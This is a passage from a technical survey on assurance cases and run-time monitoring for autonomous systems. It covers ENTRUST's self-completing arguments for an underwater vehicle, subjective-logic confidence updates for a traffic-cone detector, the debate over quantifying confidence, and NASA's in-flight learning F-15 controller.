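A monitor can check an assumption only if someone has identified it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, or to the hazard analysis and description of the environment behind them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single sensor failing. Checking the listed assumptions more carefully would not have solved that problem.

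Deriving the assumptions from a proof should reduce the number that people forget. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) replaces the perception network with a simplified model and calculates conditions on its outputs that would keep the whole system safe. Monitors then check the real network against these conditions. Because the conditions are derived from the model, the method can still miss a danger that the model leaves out.

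General anomaly detectors cannot cover all the rest, because some dangers arise without unusual inputs. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* studies cases in which a system's behavior changes without a distribution shift in its data. Existing detectors look for such shifts, so they are poorly suited to these cases. On the taxiing aircraft, for example, a steering fault could slowly change how the aircraft responded while the camera images still looked normal. A detector that compares images with the training data would miss this fault.

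Collins's position monitors would do better in this example, because they measure the distance from the centerline whatever the cause of the error. Monitoring the dangerous outcome directly requires fewer assumptions than monitoring everything that could lead to it. But the fallback also depends on assumptions, because the Collins system uses stored braking profiles to predict where the aircraft will stop. If the runway is icier than the profiles allow for, the software may order a halt too late, and none of the four monitors measures how well the brakes grip.

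## Arguments completed or re-evaluated by running software

When a monitored assumption fails, the usual response is to slow down or stop, which is wasteful if the machine could safely continue in another way. A vehicle with one faulty sensor may have two good ones left, but it needs an argument that the new arrangement is acceptable. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, presents ENTRUST, a method that lets the vehicle's own software finish that argument. Engineers leave some of the evidence blank before deployment, and the software fills it in each time it reconfigures the vehicle.

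### The blanks in the argument

The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that measures a property of the ocean, such as temperature or salinity, along its route. Its three sensors measure this property at different rates and use different amounts of energy. The controller chooses the vehicle's speed and which sensors to switch on.

| Requirement | Content | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
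| R1 | Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres | In operation |
| R2 | Use at most 120 joules on the sensors per 10 metres | In operation |
| R3 | Among configurations that meet R1 and R2, choose the one with the lowest cost | In operation |
| R4 | Stop if the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate | Before deployment |

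The cost in R3 is *E* + 200/*v*, where *E* is the sensors' energy use per 10 metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. Lower energy use and a quicker mission both reduce it.

The top claim is that the vehicle always satisfies its requirements. One branch supports this claim for the current configuration, and another supports the claim that the controller will find and adopt a suitable configuration after a change. Requirement R4 applies whatever the configuration, so the researchers could support it in advance. They used UPPAAL, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, to show that the controller orders a stop whenever its analysis overruns. They also used it to verify nine general properties, such as that the controller never gets stuck, each in less than 12 minutes. The vehicle runs the verified models directly, which avoids the errors that translating them into code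 could introduce.

The evidence for the other three requirements stays blank because it depends on how fast the sensors are working at the time.

### When a sensor degrades

To fill in the blanks, the controller uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates probabilities and averages from a model of the system's states instead of estimating them from repeated runs. For R1, the calculation amounts roughly to

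accurate measurements per 10 metres = (10/*v*) × Σ *rᵢpᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the sensors that are on, *rᵢ* is a sensor's measurements per second, and *pᵢ* is the probability that a measurement is accurate enough at that speed.

In the worked example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking 4 measurements per second. Sensor 3 then drops to 1 per second. The total falls from about 29 measurements per 10 metres to 18, of which only 13 are accurate enough, so the vehicle no longer meets R1.

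The controller checks 147 configurations, made up of seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds. It discards those that break R1 or R2 and picks the one that best meets R3, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 uses more energy per measurement than sensor 3 but takes 5 measurements per second. The two sensors together need about 77 joules per 10 metres, plus a small amount for switching. The controller turns sensor 1 on, turns sensor 3 off and adjusts the speed. The software then writes the new configuration into the argument, adds the results as evidence for R1 to R3, and stores this version of the case so that auditors can inspect it later.

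Calinescu and colleagues simulated 2,100 seconds of operation with several such faults. When sensors 2 and 3 both degraded, the vehicle slowed to 2.1 metres per second and used sensor 1 alone. It would have taken only 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres with its original configuration. In 120 further trials with randomly chosen energy costs and priorities, the controller adopted a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

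Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, within the limit in R4. The vehicle travels about 4 metres in that time. But the number of configurations roughly doubles with each extra sensor. A vehicle with six sensors and the same choice of speeds would have 1,323, which would take 13 seconds to check even at 10 milliseconds each. The researchers consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, some of the same researchers often cut the selection time by more than a factor of ten by storing recent results and checking likely configurations in advance, but they had not yet built this into ENTRUST.

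### What people still have to supply

The software adds new evidence for claims that people have already written, but it cannot determine whether the check matches the claim. R1 seems to apply to every 10-metre stretch, but the formula that the controller checks concerns the average. If measurements arrive at random, as the model assumes, a configuration that averages exactly 20 measurements per 10 metres will fall short on about 47 per cent of stretches. The argument would still show R1 as satisfied. Calinescu and colleagues leave the correctness of the requirements, including their translation into formulas, to the wider assurance case.

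The model also needs correct inputs. In the vehicle example, only a change in a sensor's measurement rate triggers a new analysis. A dirty sensor could keep measuring at its normal rate but get more measurements wrong. The controller would then not start a new analysis, and the old evidence would stay in place. ENTRUST allows engineers to use observations to update the probability that a measurement is wrong, but this requires something on board that can recognise a wrong measurement.

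The software cannot address new hazards. None of the four requirements mentions obstacles, so if the vehicle met a fishing net, there would be no blank for the software to fill. The argument includes claims that engineers have identified the ways the system can fail and that the requirements cover them, but engineers have to support these claims by conventional means.

The main difficulty for a system that learns is the kind of evidence required. ENTRUST can produce evidence within seconds because it only does a calculation on a small model. In the taxiing argument, a retrained network needs new accuracy tests to replace Sn1, and the aircraft cannot run them while taxiing because it has no independent record of its position.

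ENTRUST's second example suggests a partial solution. A currency-trading system chooses between two suppliers for each of six services, using only each supplier's reliability, response time and price. When the reliability of one source of market data fell from 97.6 to 90 per cent, the system's controller switched to the other supplier. Engineers could treat a retrained network as a new supplier, without modelling how it works inside. They would still have to measure its failure rate before the controller could use the network.

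### Re-evaluating the existing evidence

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, present a method that covers evidence from development as well as from operation. Items of evidence in the case carry a small program that checks the file behind them. One such file is a spreadsheet of failure rates for a sensor's power supply. The safety-related parts have a total rate of 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 could be dangerous and escape the safety mechanisms. The program calculates

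1 − 8.5/129 ≈ 93 per cent

and compares the result with a target of 90 per cent. One of the safety mechanisms corrects 99 per cent of the microcontroller's memory failures. If an engineer replaced it with one that corrected only 90 per cent, the result would fall to 86 per cent, and the next evaluation would mark the evidence as failed.

The same mechanism can check live data. Wei and colleagues connected the assurance case of another underwater vehicle to simulated sensor readings, because the real vehicle was not ready for trials. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checks that the reported distance, depth and speed of an obstacle are within set ranges. If a reading is out of range, that part of the case becomes invalid, and the vehicle can stop in response.

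This is a weak test of a sensor. A sensor stuck at 40 metres would pass while the vehicle approached a wall, because 40 metres is within the permitted range. The stored readings start at zero, which also passes, and the published rule ignores the time stamp, so the claim would remain valid even if the sensor had never sent any data.

Speed is another limit. The smallest test set, with 109 elements, took 0.1 seconds to evaluate, and the largest real set, with 5,689 elements, took 4.1 seconds. Only a small live part of a case could therefore be evaluated within a 50-millisecond cycle.

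The method looks more useful for repeating checks during development. One engineer with the full set of tools took 87 minutes to develop the power supply and its case, including the steps that prepare the case for operation. Another engineer, working by hand and without those steps, took 505 minutes. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may reflect the people involved.

### Showing the evidence to ground staff

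In NASA's rover project, Sljivo and colleagues linked the assurance case to the screens ground staff use to supervise the rovers. They used FRET, a tool that converts a restricted form of English into logic, to write requirements for the safeguards in their bow-tie diagrams. Two other tools, Copilot and R2U2, turned the logic into monitors that run on the rover and report to the ground.

One requirement is that the quality of the rover's position estimate must improve within one second if it becomes critical. In a test with one rover, R2U2 found violations only at startup. But R2U2 ran only once a second, so it could miss a brief lapse between checks and could not time a one-second limit precisely. Copilot re-evaluates its monitors whenever new data arrive, and its compiler can produce a proof that the generated code matches the specification.

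The chain worked as far as the ground-control screen. The researchers had planned the link back to the assurance case but not built it, so ground staff could watch a safeguard fail repeatedly while the case still included the assumption that it worked.

### The inspection robot

In 2025, Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed a more complete cycle in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation at four points. The robot slows down if radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one.

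| Stage | Implemented | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Formal checks of the robot's control logic and of the risks to its mission; software that regenerates the argument from the risk results | – |
| Operation | – | Monitors for assumptions about the sensors and controller; a confidence score for each claim, which reopens the claim if it falls below a threshold such as 0.95 |
| After a change | – | A list of valid, invalid and uncertain claims; a plan for replacing evidence, based on its cost and importance to safety |

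A plug-in called PRISM2GSN regenerates the argument. When an engineer saves the file of properties to check, the plug-in runs the PRISM model checker and writes a new argument for AdvoCATE, with one sub-claim and one item of evidence per property. This removes copying errors. But the plug-in responds only to changes in the property file, so if an engineer changed only the model of the robot, the argument would be out of date. For some properties, the result is a number, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, and a person still has to decide whether that number is low enough.

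One of the published properties shows how an automatic update can preserve a mistake. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula requires only that every mission eventually reaches a moment when radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in that mode, so a robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second could satisfy it. The researchers' separate check of the control logic does test the response to each reading, but engineers have to link its results to the argument by hand.

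The example has no learned components. The researchers list them as future work, along with the monitors and the tools for handling changes.

### Rules for revising a claim

These systems repeat checks that engineers specified in advance and have no rule for unplanned evidence, such as a near miss or a reviewer's objection. Several proposals from 2026 cover how to record such evidence and respond to it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for each doubt about an assurance case. The form lists the affected claim or evidence, the event that raises the doubt, how engineers monitor it and the remaining risk.

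*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, would attach similar information to the approval itself. Each approval would state the conditions that invalidate it and the monitoring that detects them. For the taxiing aircraft, an obvious condition would be a change of network version, which a monitor that checks only the inputs would miss. Any of these conditions would trigger a reassessment, so engineers would not have to repeat every test continuously. *R-BED* labels these parts of the framework as proposed.

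The reassessment also has to be quick enough to be useful. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that repeating a full audit after every change provides no bounded route from the change to a decision on each affected release. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) suggests updating the assurance case as part of approving each software adaptation. A robot could then adapt only if the new evidence supported the change. This would suit online learning better than a review after the mission, provided a tool could verify each new set of parameters fast enough.

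How far a given piece of evidence should change a claim is still largely unsettled. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of cases that a rule would have to distinguish. A distribution shift may invalidate the data behind a monitor's threshold without making the system unsafe. If a new component still meets the agreed conditions on its outputs, engineers may need to recheck only that component. In the taxiing argument, if a retrained network's errors stayed within the limits assumed in the controller simulations, Sn1 would have to be replaced but Sn2 could stay the same. A change to what the outputs mean could invalidate several claims that depend on them.

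Zheng and colleagues write that principled rules for such cases still need developing, and warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field observations into a single confidence score. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also finds no unified standards for managing changing evidence, and lists the computational difficulty of automatically restructuring an argument as another obstacle. The most definite rules so far cover much narrower evidence. Herd and Heinemann, for example, use safety violations to update claims about a traffic-cone detector.

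## Traffic-cone detection: updating a claim from safety indicators

The update rule for the cone detector uses safety performance indicators, which come from UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard sets out claims for the safety case and lets manufacturers choose much of the evidence, without prescribing particular perception tests. For the claim that a car perceives its surroundings well enough, manufacturers must give at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that aren't there).

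UL 4600 originally defined the indicators loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. A blog post, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), proposed a stricter definition, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) attributes to the standard itself. Under this definition, an indicator must come from measurement, have a threshold, and bear on a specific claim in the safety case. A camera's 1 per cent miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because whether it is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch. Smooth cornering matters to passengers, but it isn't an indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

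If the metric crosses its threshold, the linked claim is false and the safety case needs repair. A single incident may not cross it. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, the first may be the one it allowed for, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether incidents are too frequent.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as one sensor missing a pedestrian or a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

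### Choosing what to monitor

The standard's definition doesn't specify which indicators a safety case needs. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) derives them from the safety argument. Before deployment, engineers ask what could undermine each element of the argument during operation. They write each answer as a challenge to that element, name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, and decide what to monitor and when to act. The paper's example is a self-driving car's object detector.

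| Challenge | What the operator monitors | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The surroundings differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images outside the test distribution |
| The detection software has changed | Software version | A version that nobody approved |
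| The camera is out of calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |

The version check, which the taxiing argument lacked, came from asking how each claim could fail. A team that starts with the sensors it already has could easily overlook this check.

A trigger starts an investigation. If other sensors still detect the pedestrians that the camera misses, engineers may record a rebuttal and leave the claim in place. Otherwise the operator might lower the speed limit, avoid certain places or take the fleet off the road, and the safety case has to include the new restriction.

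The 10 per cent trigger needs more data than the table suggests. Suppose the tests showed 10 misses per 1,000 miles, so that more than 11 would trip the trigger. If misses occur at random, a fleet exactly as good as in the tests would trip it in about 30 per cent of 1,000-mile periods. Over 100,000 miles, the chance of such a false alarm falls below 1 in 1,000. The operator also has to know about the misses. A common method is to compare several sensors and count how often each disagrees with the majority, but this leaves out any pedestrian that most of them miss.

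In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) also derive indicators from doubts about claims, for a function that helps a car drive through construction zones. Herd and Heinemann, whose group works at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich, chose a similar function. Their 2026 study addresses the next step, which is deciding how far a violation of an indicator should lower confidence in the claim.

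### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The study uses subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that may be incomplete. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. The 2 is conventional, and a larger number would make uncertainty fall more slowly. Subjective logic distinguishes having no observations from having seen half of 1,000 tests fail, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

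In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. The opinion about its performance is therefore

belief = 2,334/2,442 ≈ 0.9558

disbelief = 106/2,442 ≈ 0.0434

uncertainty = 2/2,442 ≈ 0.0008.

The researchers thought this was too certain, since the test images might not represent real construction zones well, so they added uncertainty by judgment.

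The calculation also uses the share of cones detected, 0.96, as the degree of belief in the claim, but the right degree of belief depends on the detection rate required. If the safety requirement is to detect 90 per cent of cones, the results from 2,440 cones leave almost no doubt that the detector meets it under test conditions, so 0.96 is too low. If the requirement is 97 per cent, the same results make it almost certain that the detector fails, so 0.96 is far too high.

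In operation, the monitor checks camera frames in groups of 10. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The same formulas then give an opinion about whether the indicator holds.

| Violations in 10 frames | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
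| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

### Fusion and penalty

The update has two steps. The first, cumulative fusion, combines the opinion from the 10 frames with the existing opinion about the claim. For opinions that come from counts, this means adding the counts, so 10 good frames turn 2,334 successes into 2,344. Uncertainty falls with every group of frames, whether the results are good or bad.

The second step, the penalty, moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the 10 frames, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The researchers call this operation a refuting challenger. It comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), who worked out how defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) should affect opinions in subjective logic. If there are no violations, there is no disbelief in the frames, so the penalty has no effect.

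Fusion alone would be an ordinary Bayesian update, like the one Denney and Pai used for barriers. Such an update gives each frame the same weight, so a long record of success hides a sudden failure. Herd and Heinemann departed from it because they wanted violations to count for more than good frames. A violation should prompt action at once because it may mean the claim is false, while a few good frames support the claim only weakly.

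The table below compares the two methods, assuming that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the 10 frames. The right-hand columns start with an illustrative uncertainty of 0.2 and reduce belief and disbelief in proportion.

| Violations in 10 frames | Full test counts: Bayesian | Full test counts: with penalty | Added uncertainty: Bayesian | Added uncertainty: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
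| Belief before update | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.159 | 0.383 | 0.064 |

With the full test counts, the Bayesian belief hardly moves even when all 10 frames are violations. The penalty fixes this, but three bad frames then have the same effect as reclassifying about 585 earlier successes as failures. Restoring the original belief would take about 1,330 groups of good frames, compared with two groups when using the added uncertainty instead.

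The added uncertainty has a large effect because it determines how many observations the tests count as. At an uncertainty of 0.2, they count as only eight, so a single group of 10 frames outweighs the whole test campaign. At 0.1, they count as 18. An engineer who adds uncertainty out of caution also makes the claim easier to restore after a violation, probably without intending to.

If the initial uncertainty is 0.3, a group with one violation raises belief from 0.67 to 0.74, because the nine good frames outweigh the penalty. This defeats the purpose of the penalty, since the researchers required any violation to lower confidence immediately.

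A low but steady rate of violations has the opposite effect. Each good frame adds a fixed amount of support, but each violation removes a share of the support accumulated so far. Total support therefore levels off while the number of observations keeps growing, and belief falls towards zero. Starting from the full test counts, 100 groups with one violation each would reduce belief to 3 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under Bayesian updating. Even with one violation per 1,000 frames, belief would fall below 10 per cent after about 120,000 frames, or a little over three hours at 10 frames per second. The rule suits a requirement that allows no violations, but not one that allows a certain number.

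### Results in the simulator

The detector, a version of the YOLO vision program, ran in the CARLA driving simulator. In the main example, it misjudged several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start.

Three further scenarios show how the opinion develops under different conditions.

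| Scenario | Change in the opinion |
|---|---|
| Repeated violations | Belief falls, disbelief rises and uncertainty shrinks |
| No violations | Belief rises and uncertainty shrinks |
| Short drive at night | Some uncertainty remains because there are few observations |

These results show that the formulas work as designed, but not whether 0.7 is the right level of belief after a given run of violations, or whether a drop in belief gives useful warning of danger. Herd and Heinemann did not compare the opinions with collisions or with the alarms a simpler monitor would have raised.

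The night scenario also shows a limit of the uncertainty figure, which accounts for the number of observations but not their relevance. If the car had first driven all day without a violation, the uncertainty would have been very low at nightfall, even though daytime frames are weak evidence of how well detection works in the dark.

### What the monitor counts as evidence

The monitor can count missed cones only because the simulator records where every cone is. On a real road, a missed cone goes unnoticed unless another sensor detects it or someone checks the recordings later. Neither check is perfect, and reviewing recordings is too slow for the immediate penalty that motivated the method.

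The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so driving on an empty motorway would increase belief that the detector can find cones. Starting from an uncertainty of 0.2, 1,000 empty frames would raise that belief from 0.765 to 0.998 without the detector having found a single cone. Denney and Pai's count of successes for perception failover had the same flaw. The remedy for both is to count only the frames in which there was something to detect.

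Even when there are cones, the threshold is lenient. If a frame contains five cones and the detector misses two, the frame counts as a success. A detector that did this in every frame would find 60 per cent of cones, compared with 95.66 per cent in the tests, yet belief in its performance would keep rising. The test counts refer to cones and the operational counts to frames, so adding them mixes two measures. The monitor also ignores false positives, so reporting imaginary cones would not count against the detector, even though it might make the car brake.

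Neighbouring frames are not independent either. The method assumes that groups of frames are independent, but at 10 frames per second each group covers only one second. If a lorry blocked the view and the detector missed most of the cones for three seconds, the monitor would record three groups of 10 violations. Starting from the full test counts, this single event would reduce belief to below 1 per cent. Long stretches of easy road cause the opposite error by making uncertainty shrink too fast. The researchers plan to model the links between groups, and suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations. Waiting would prevent some overreactions, but it would also lose some of the speed that the penalty was meant to provide.

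The detector did not learn during the study. The researchers suggest that low confidence could prompt engineers to collect more data and retrain it. After retraining, the test counts and the operating record would describe the old detector, and the method has no rule for how much of either to keep. The researchers also suggest increasing uncertainty as evidence gets older. Engineers could adapt this by increasing uncertainty after each retraining too, but they would have to choose the amount by judgment, and that choice would greatly affect all later results.

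### Whether confidence should be a number

Some safety engineers object to calculating confidence in an argument at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center examined 12 methods for doing so in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that nine gave implausible results and that the published examples for the other three did not allow a fair test. For most of the methods, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, but it used the same data to set up the method and to test it.

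One of their counterexamples applies directly to cumulative fusion. It concerns an airport X-ray machine that must not give anyone too much radiation. A formal proof gives 95 per cent belief that the software is correct, and a failed test gives 95 per cent disbelief, each with 5 per cent uncertainty. Fusing them produces 49 per cent belief and 49 per cent disbelief. Adding a code review that finds nothing wrong, with only 60 per cent belief, raises belief in the software to 51 per cent. Belief that the machine is safe is 91 per cent, partly because a timer also limits the dose. But the test may have failed because of a wrong compiler setting, which neither the proof nor the review would reveal. Engineers should find out why the test failed, but they could use the high belief in safety as an excuse not to.

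The penalty step would handle part of this example well. If the failed test acted as a challenger, belief in the software would fall from 49 to about 2 per cent. But belief that the machine is safe would still be about 82 per cent because of the timer, so someone who looked only at the top-level claim could miss the problem.

In another counterexample, the level of support depends on how engineers divide up the hazards. The argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence that one of them is controlled is very poor, but a method based on a related theory still rates the main safety claim as 77 per cent supported. If engineers describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, support drops to 8 per cent, although the system and the evidence are the same.

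Graydon and Holloway anticipated several replies from supporters. One is that a method works well on average despite a few odd cases, but only experiments or historical data could show this. Another is that authorities have to judge confidence somehow, but people may trust an untested number more than an untested opinion. A third is that a systematic method may give the same answer every time, but this doesn't show that the answer is right, because a method that always reported "medium" would also be consistent.

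Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) gave a fuller reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They agree that numbers can mislead, and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative estimates despite engineers' concerns about the seals. But they note that words can mislead too, as when decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

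Their main answer is to calculate confidence only after reviewers have dealt with every serious doubt and judged the argument sound. This rules out the X-ray example, because the failed test would stop the assessment until someone had explained it. The calculation then helps reviewers find weak spots, compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. They also no longer propose their earlier formulas for general use, because these always produced very low confidence at the top of a large argument.

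Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how engineers divide the claims. Averaging two claims with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent gives 72.5 per cent. If engineers split the first into 10 claims at 95 per cent each, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. They call such examples contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so less confidence. Their reason holds when engineers divide one set of tests into 10 parts, but not when engineers list 10 separate hazards and have good evidence for each.

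*Certus* (2025) presents a language for writing confidence calculations, with software that checks the formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters before running them. These checks can prevent some implausible results, but they cannot make the inputs trustworthy. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends recording the reasons for accepting or dismissing each doubt.

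Bloomfield and Rushby's reply works better for approval than for operation. Reviewers can pause an assessment until they have resolved a failed test, but a car in a construction zone keeps producing new counter-evidence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a violation that casts real doubt on the claim would require an investigation rather than a lower confidence value. Herd and Heinemann partly agree, since they expect fleet operators to step in when confidence falls and auditors to review how the operators responded.

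For that purpose, the confidence value does not have to be an accurate probability, but it must fall when danger is increasing and stay steady otherwise. Graydon and Holloway proposed a similar test in 2016, checking whether low confidence goes together with more accidents. Real accidents are too rare to give a quick answer, but a driving simulator can produce thousands of runs and record which ones end in a collision.

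## Continual learning in flight control and in a US Navy framework

In the tests described so far, no network learned while the vehicle was operating. NASA flew networks that learned in flight in 2006, eleven years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used an F-15 fighter with canards, which are extra control surfaces in front of the wings. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who landed severely damaged aircraft have usually been both very skilled and very lucky. NASA wanted software that would make survival depend less on skill and luck.

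### What the networks learned

The main controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface. If a surface jams or breaks, the model is wrong and the aircraft does not respond as the pilot intends. Three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, learned corrections that reduced the difference. They needed no information about what had failed. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give equations that amount to

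correction = **W**ᵀ**B**

rate of change of **W** = −*G* (*Z* **B** + *L* |*Z*| **W**).

**B** is a list of terms built from sensor readings, commands and a constant, and **W** holds the weights, which are the parameters adjusted during learning. *Z* measures the error in the aircraft's response, including its accumulated total and its rate of change. *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* pulls the weights back towards zero to keep them from growing without limit.

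If one of the two stabilators (the horizontal surfaces at the tail) jams, raising the nose also rolls the aircraft because only one side moves. The weight connecting the pitch command to the roll correction then changes until the correction cancels most of the roll.

The engineers capped the size of the weights and made the networks ignore small errors. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, warns that once the aircraft is responding well, the remaining error is mostly sensor noise, and continued learning can spoil parameters that were already good.

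### How the engineers limited the networks

The networks ran on a single computer, but the aircraft's normal flight controls ran on four redundant channels. The engineers therefore assumed that the networks' output could jump to an extreme value at any moment. The pilots would accept a disturbance of at most 2 *g* vertically and 0.5 *g* sideways when the networks switched off (1 *g* is the acceleration due to gravity).

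A simple limit on acceleration did not achieve this. In one simulated failure, it switched the networks off at 6 *g*, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 *g*. The engineers added a floating limiter, which surrounds the correction with a window that drifts slowly towards the correction's current value. The correction can change at any speed inside the window, but at the edge the limiter slows it to the window's speed, signals the networks to stop learning and starts a timer. The aircraft returns to conventional control after a tenth of a second for pitch, or a quarter of a second for roll and yaw. With this limiter, the same failure produced a peak of about 2.3 *g*.

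For an improved version of the networks, Larson and colleagues simulated such failures throughout each planned manoeuvre. They started a new run at every half second of the manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a run loaded any part of the airframe above 80 per cent of its design limit, they did not fly that test unless further analysis cleared it.

Burken and Larson (2009) conclude in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project's verification consisted of limiting the size of the networks' inputs to the flight controls. The project had also tried to prove that learning would remain stable, but the results were inconclusive. Jacklin notes that such proofs can show that the error is bounded, but cannot give the size of the bound without a detailed model of the aircraft. The size matters because a guarantee that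 the disturbance would stay below 10 *g* would not help a pilot.

The case for flight therefore resembled Collins's taxiing architecture, in which trusted software constrains an untrusted network. Evidence about the limiter stayed valid no matter how the weights changed. The other software tests covered the learning code but not the weights it would produce in a real emergency. In one simulator test, several yaw weights grew throughout. They stayed small, and the engineers accepted the result, but the test could not show what values they would have reached on a longer flight.

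This was enough for research flights with test pilots, but by 2008 the FAA had still not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace (Jacklin, 2008, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*).

### The Confidence Tool

A limit on a network's output gives no indication of whether the network has learned the right correction. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Confidence Tool to estimate this. It treats the weights as uncertain and calculates a 95 per cent interval around each correction. Because the correction is a weighted sum, the variance that comes from the weights is

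**B**ᵀ *Σ* **B**,

where *Σ* describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends about two standard deviations to either side.

Gupta and Schumann tried it on a simulated F-15 in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. The interval was much wider after a control surface jammed than in normal flight. When the damage was close to the limit of what the controller could handle, the interval was very wide and the correction swung back and forth. In a simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the interval widened when a canard fault began and narrowed as the network adapted.

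A narrow interval shows that the weights have settled, but they may be wrong. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues acknowledge in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its neighbours. They suggest using the tool to start and stop learning, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that a modified version could guarantee a maximum error for certification, but that guarantee would require more than a narrow interval.

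It is unclear whether the tool ever ran in flight. Jacklin's 2006 slides describe it as tested on the F-15 system but do not specify whether the aircraft was flying. Neither Bomben and colleagues nor Larson and colleagues mention the tool in their accounts of the flights.

### What happened in flight

Two pilots tested the networks with simulated failures at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. Pilots rate an aircraft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), and engineers group the ratings into levels of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The project aimed to improve handling by one level after a failure. The pilots also rated the tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections get out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging.

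The table shows ratings for bringing the gunsight onto another aircraft in a 3 *g* turn with the left stabilator jammed. Lower ratings are better. Pilot B's ratings are for pitch.

| Pilot | Position of jammed stabilator | Handling, networks off | Handling, networks on | Oscillation, networks off | Oscillation, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 4° from normal | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
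| B | Normal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
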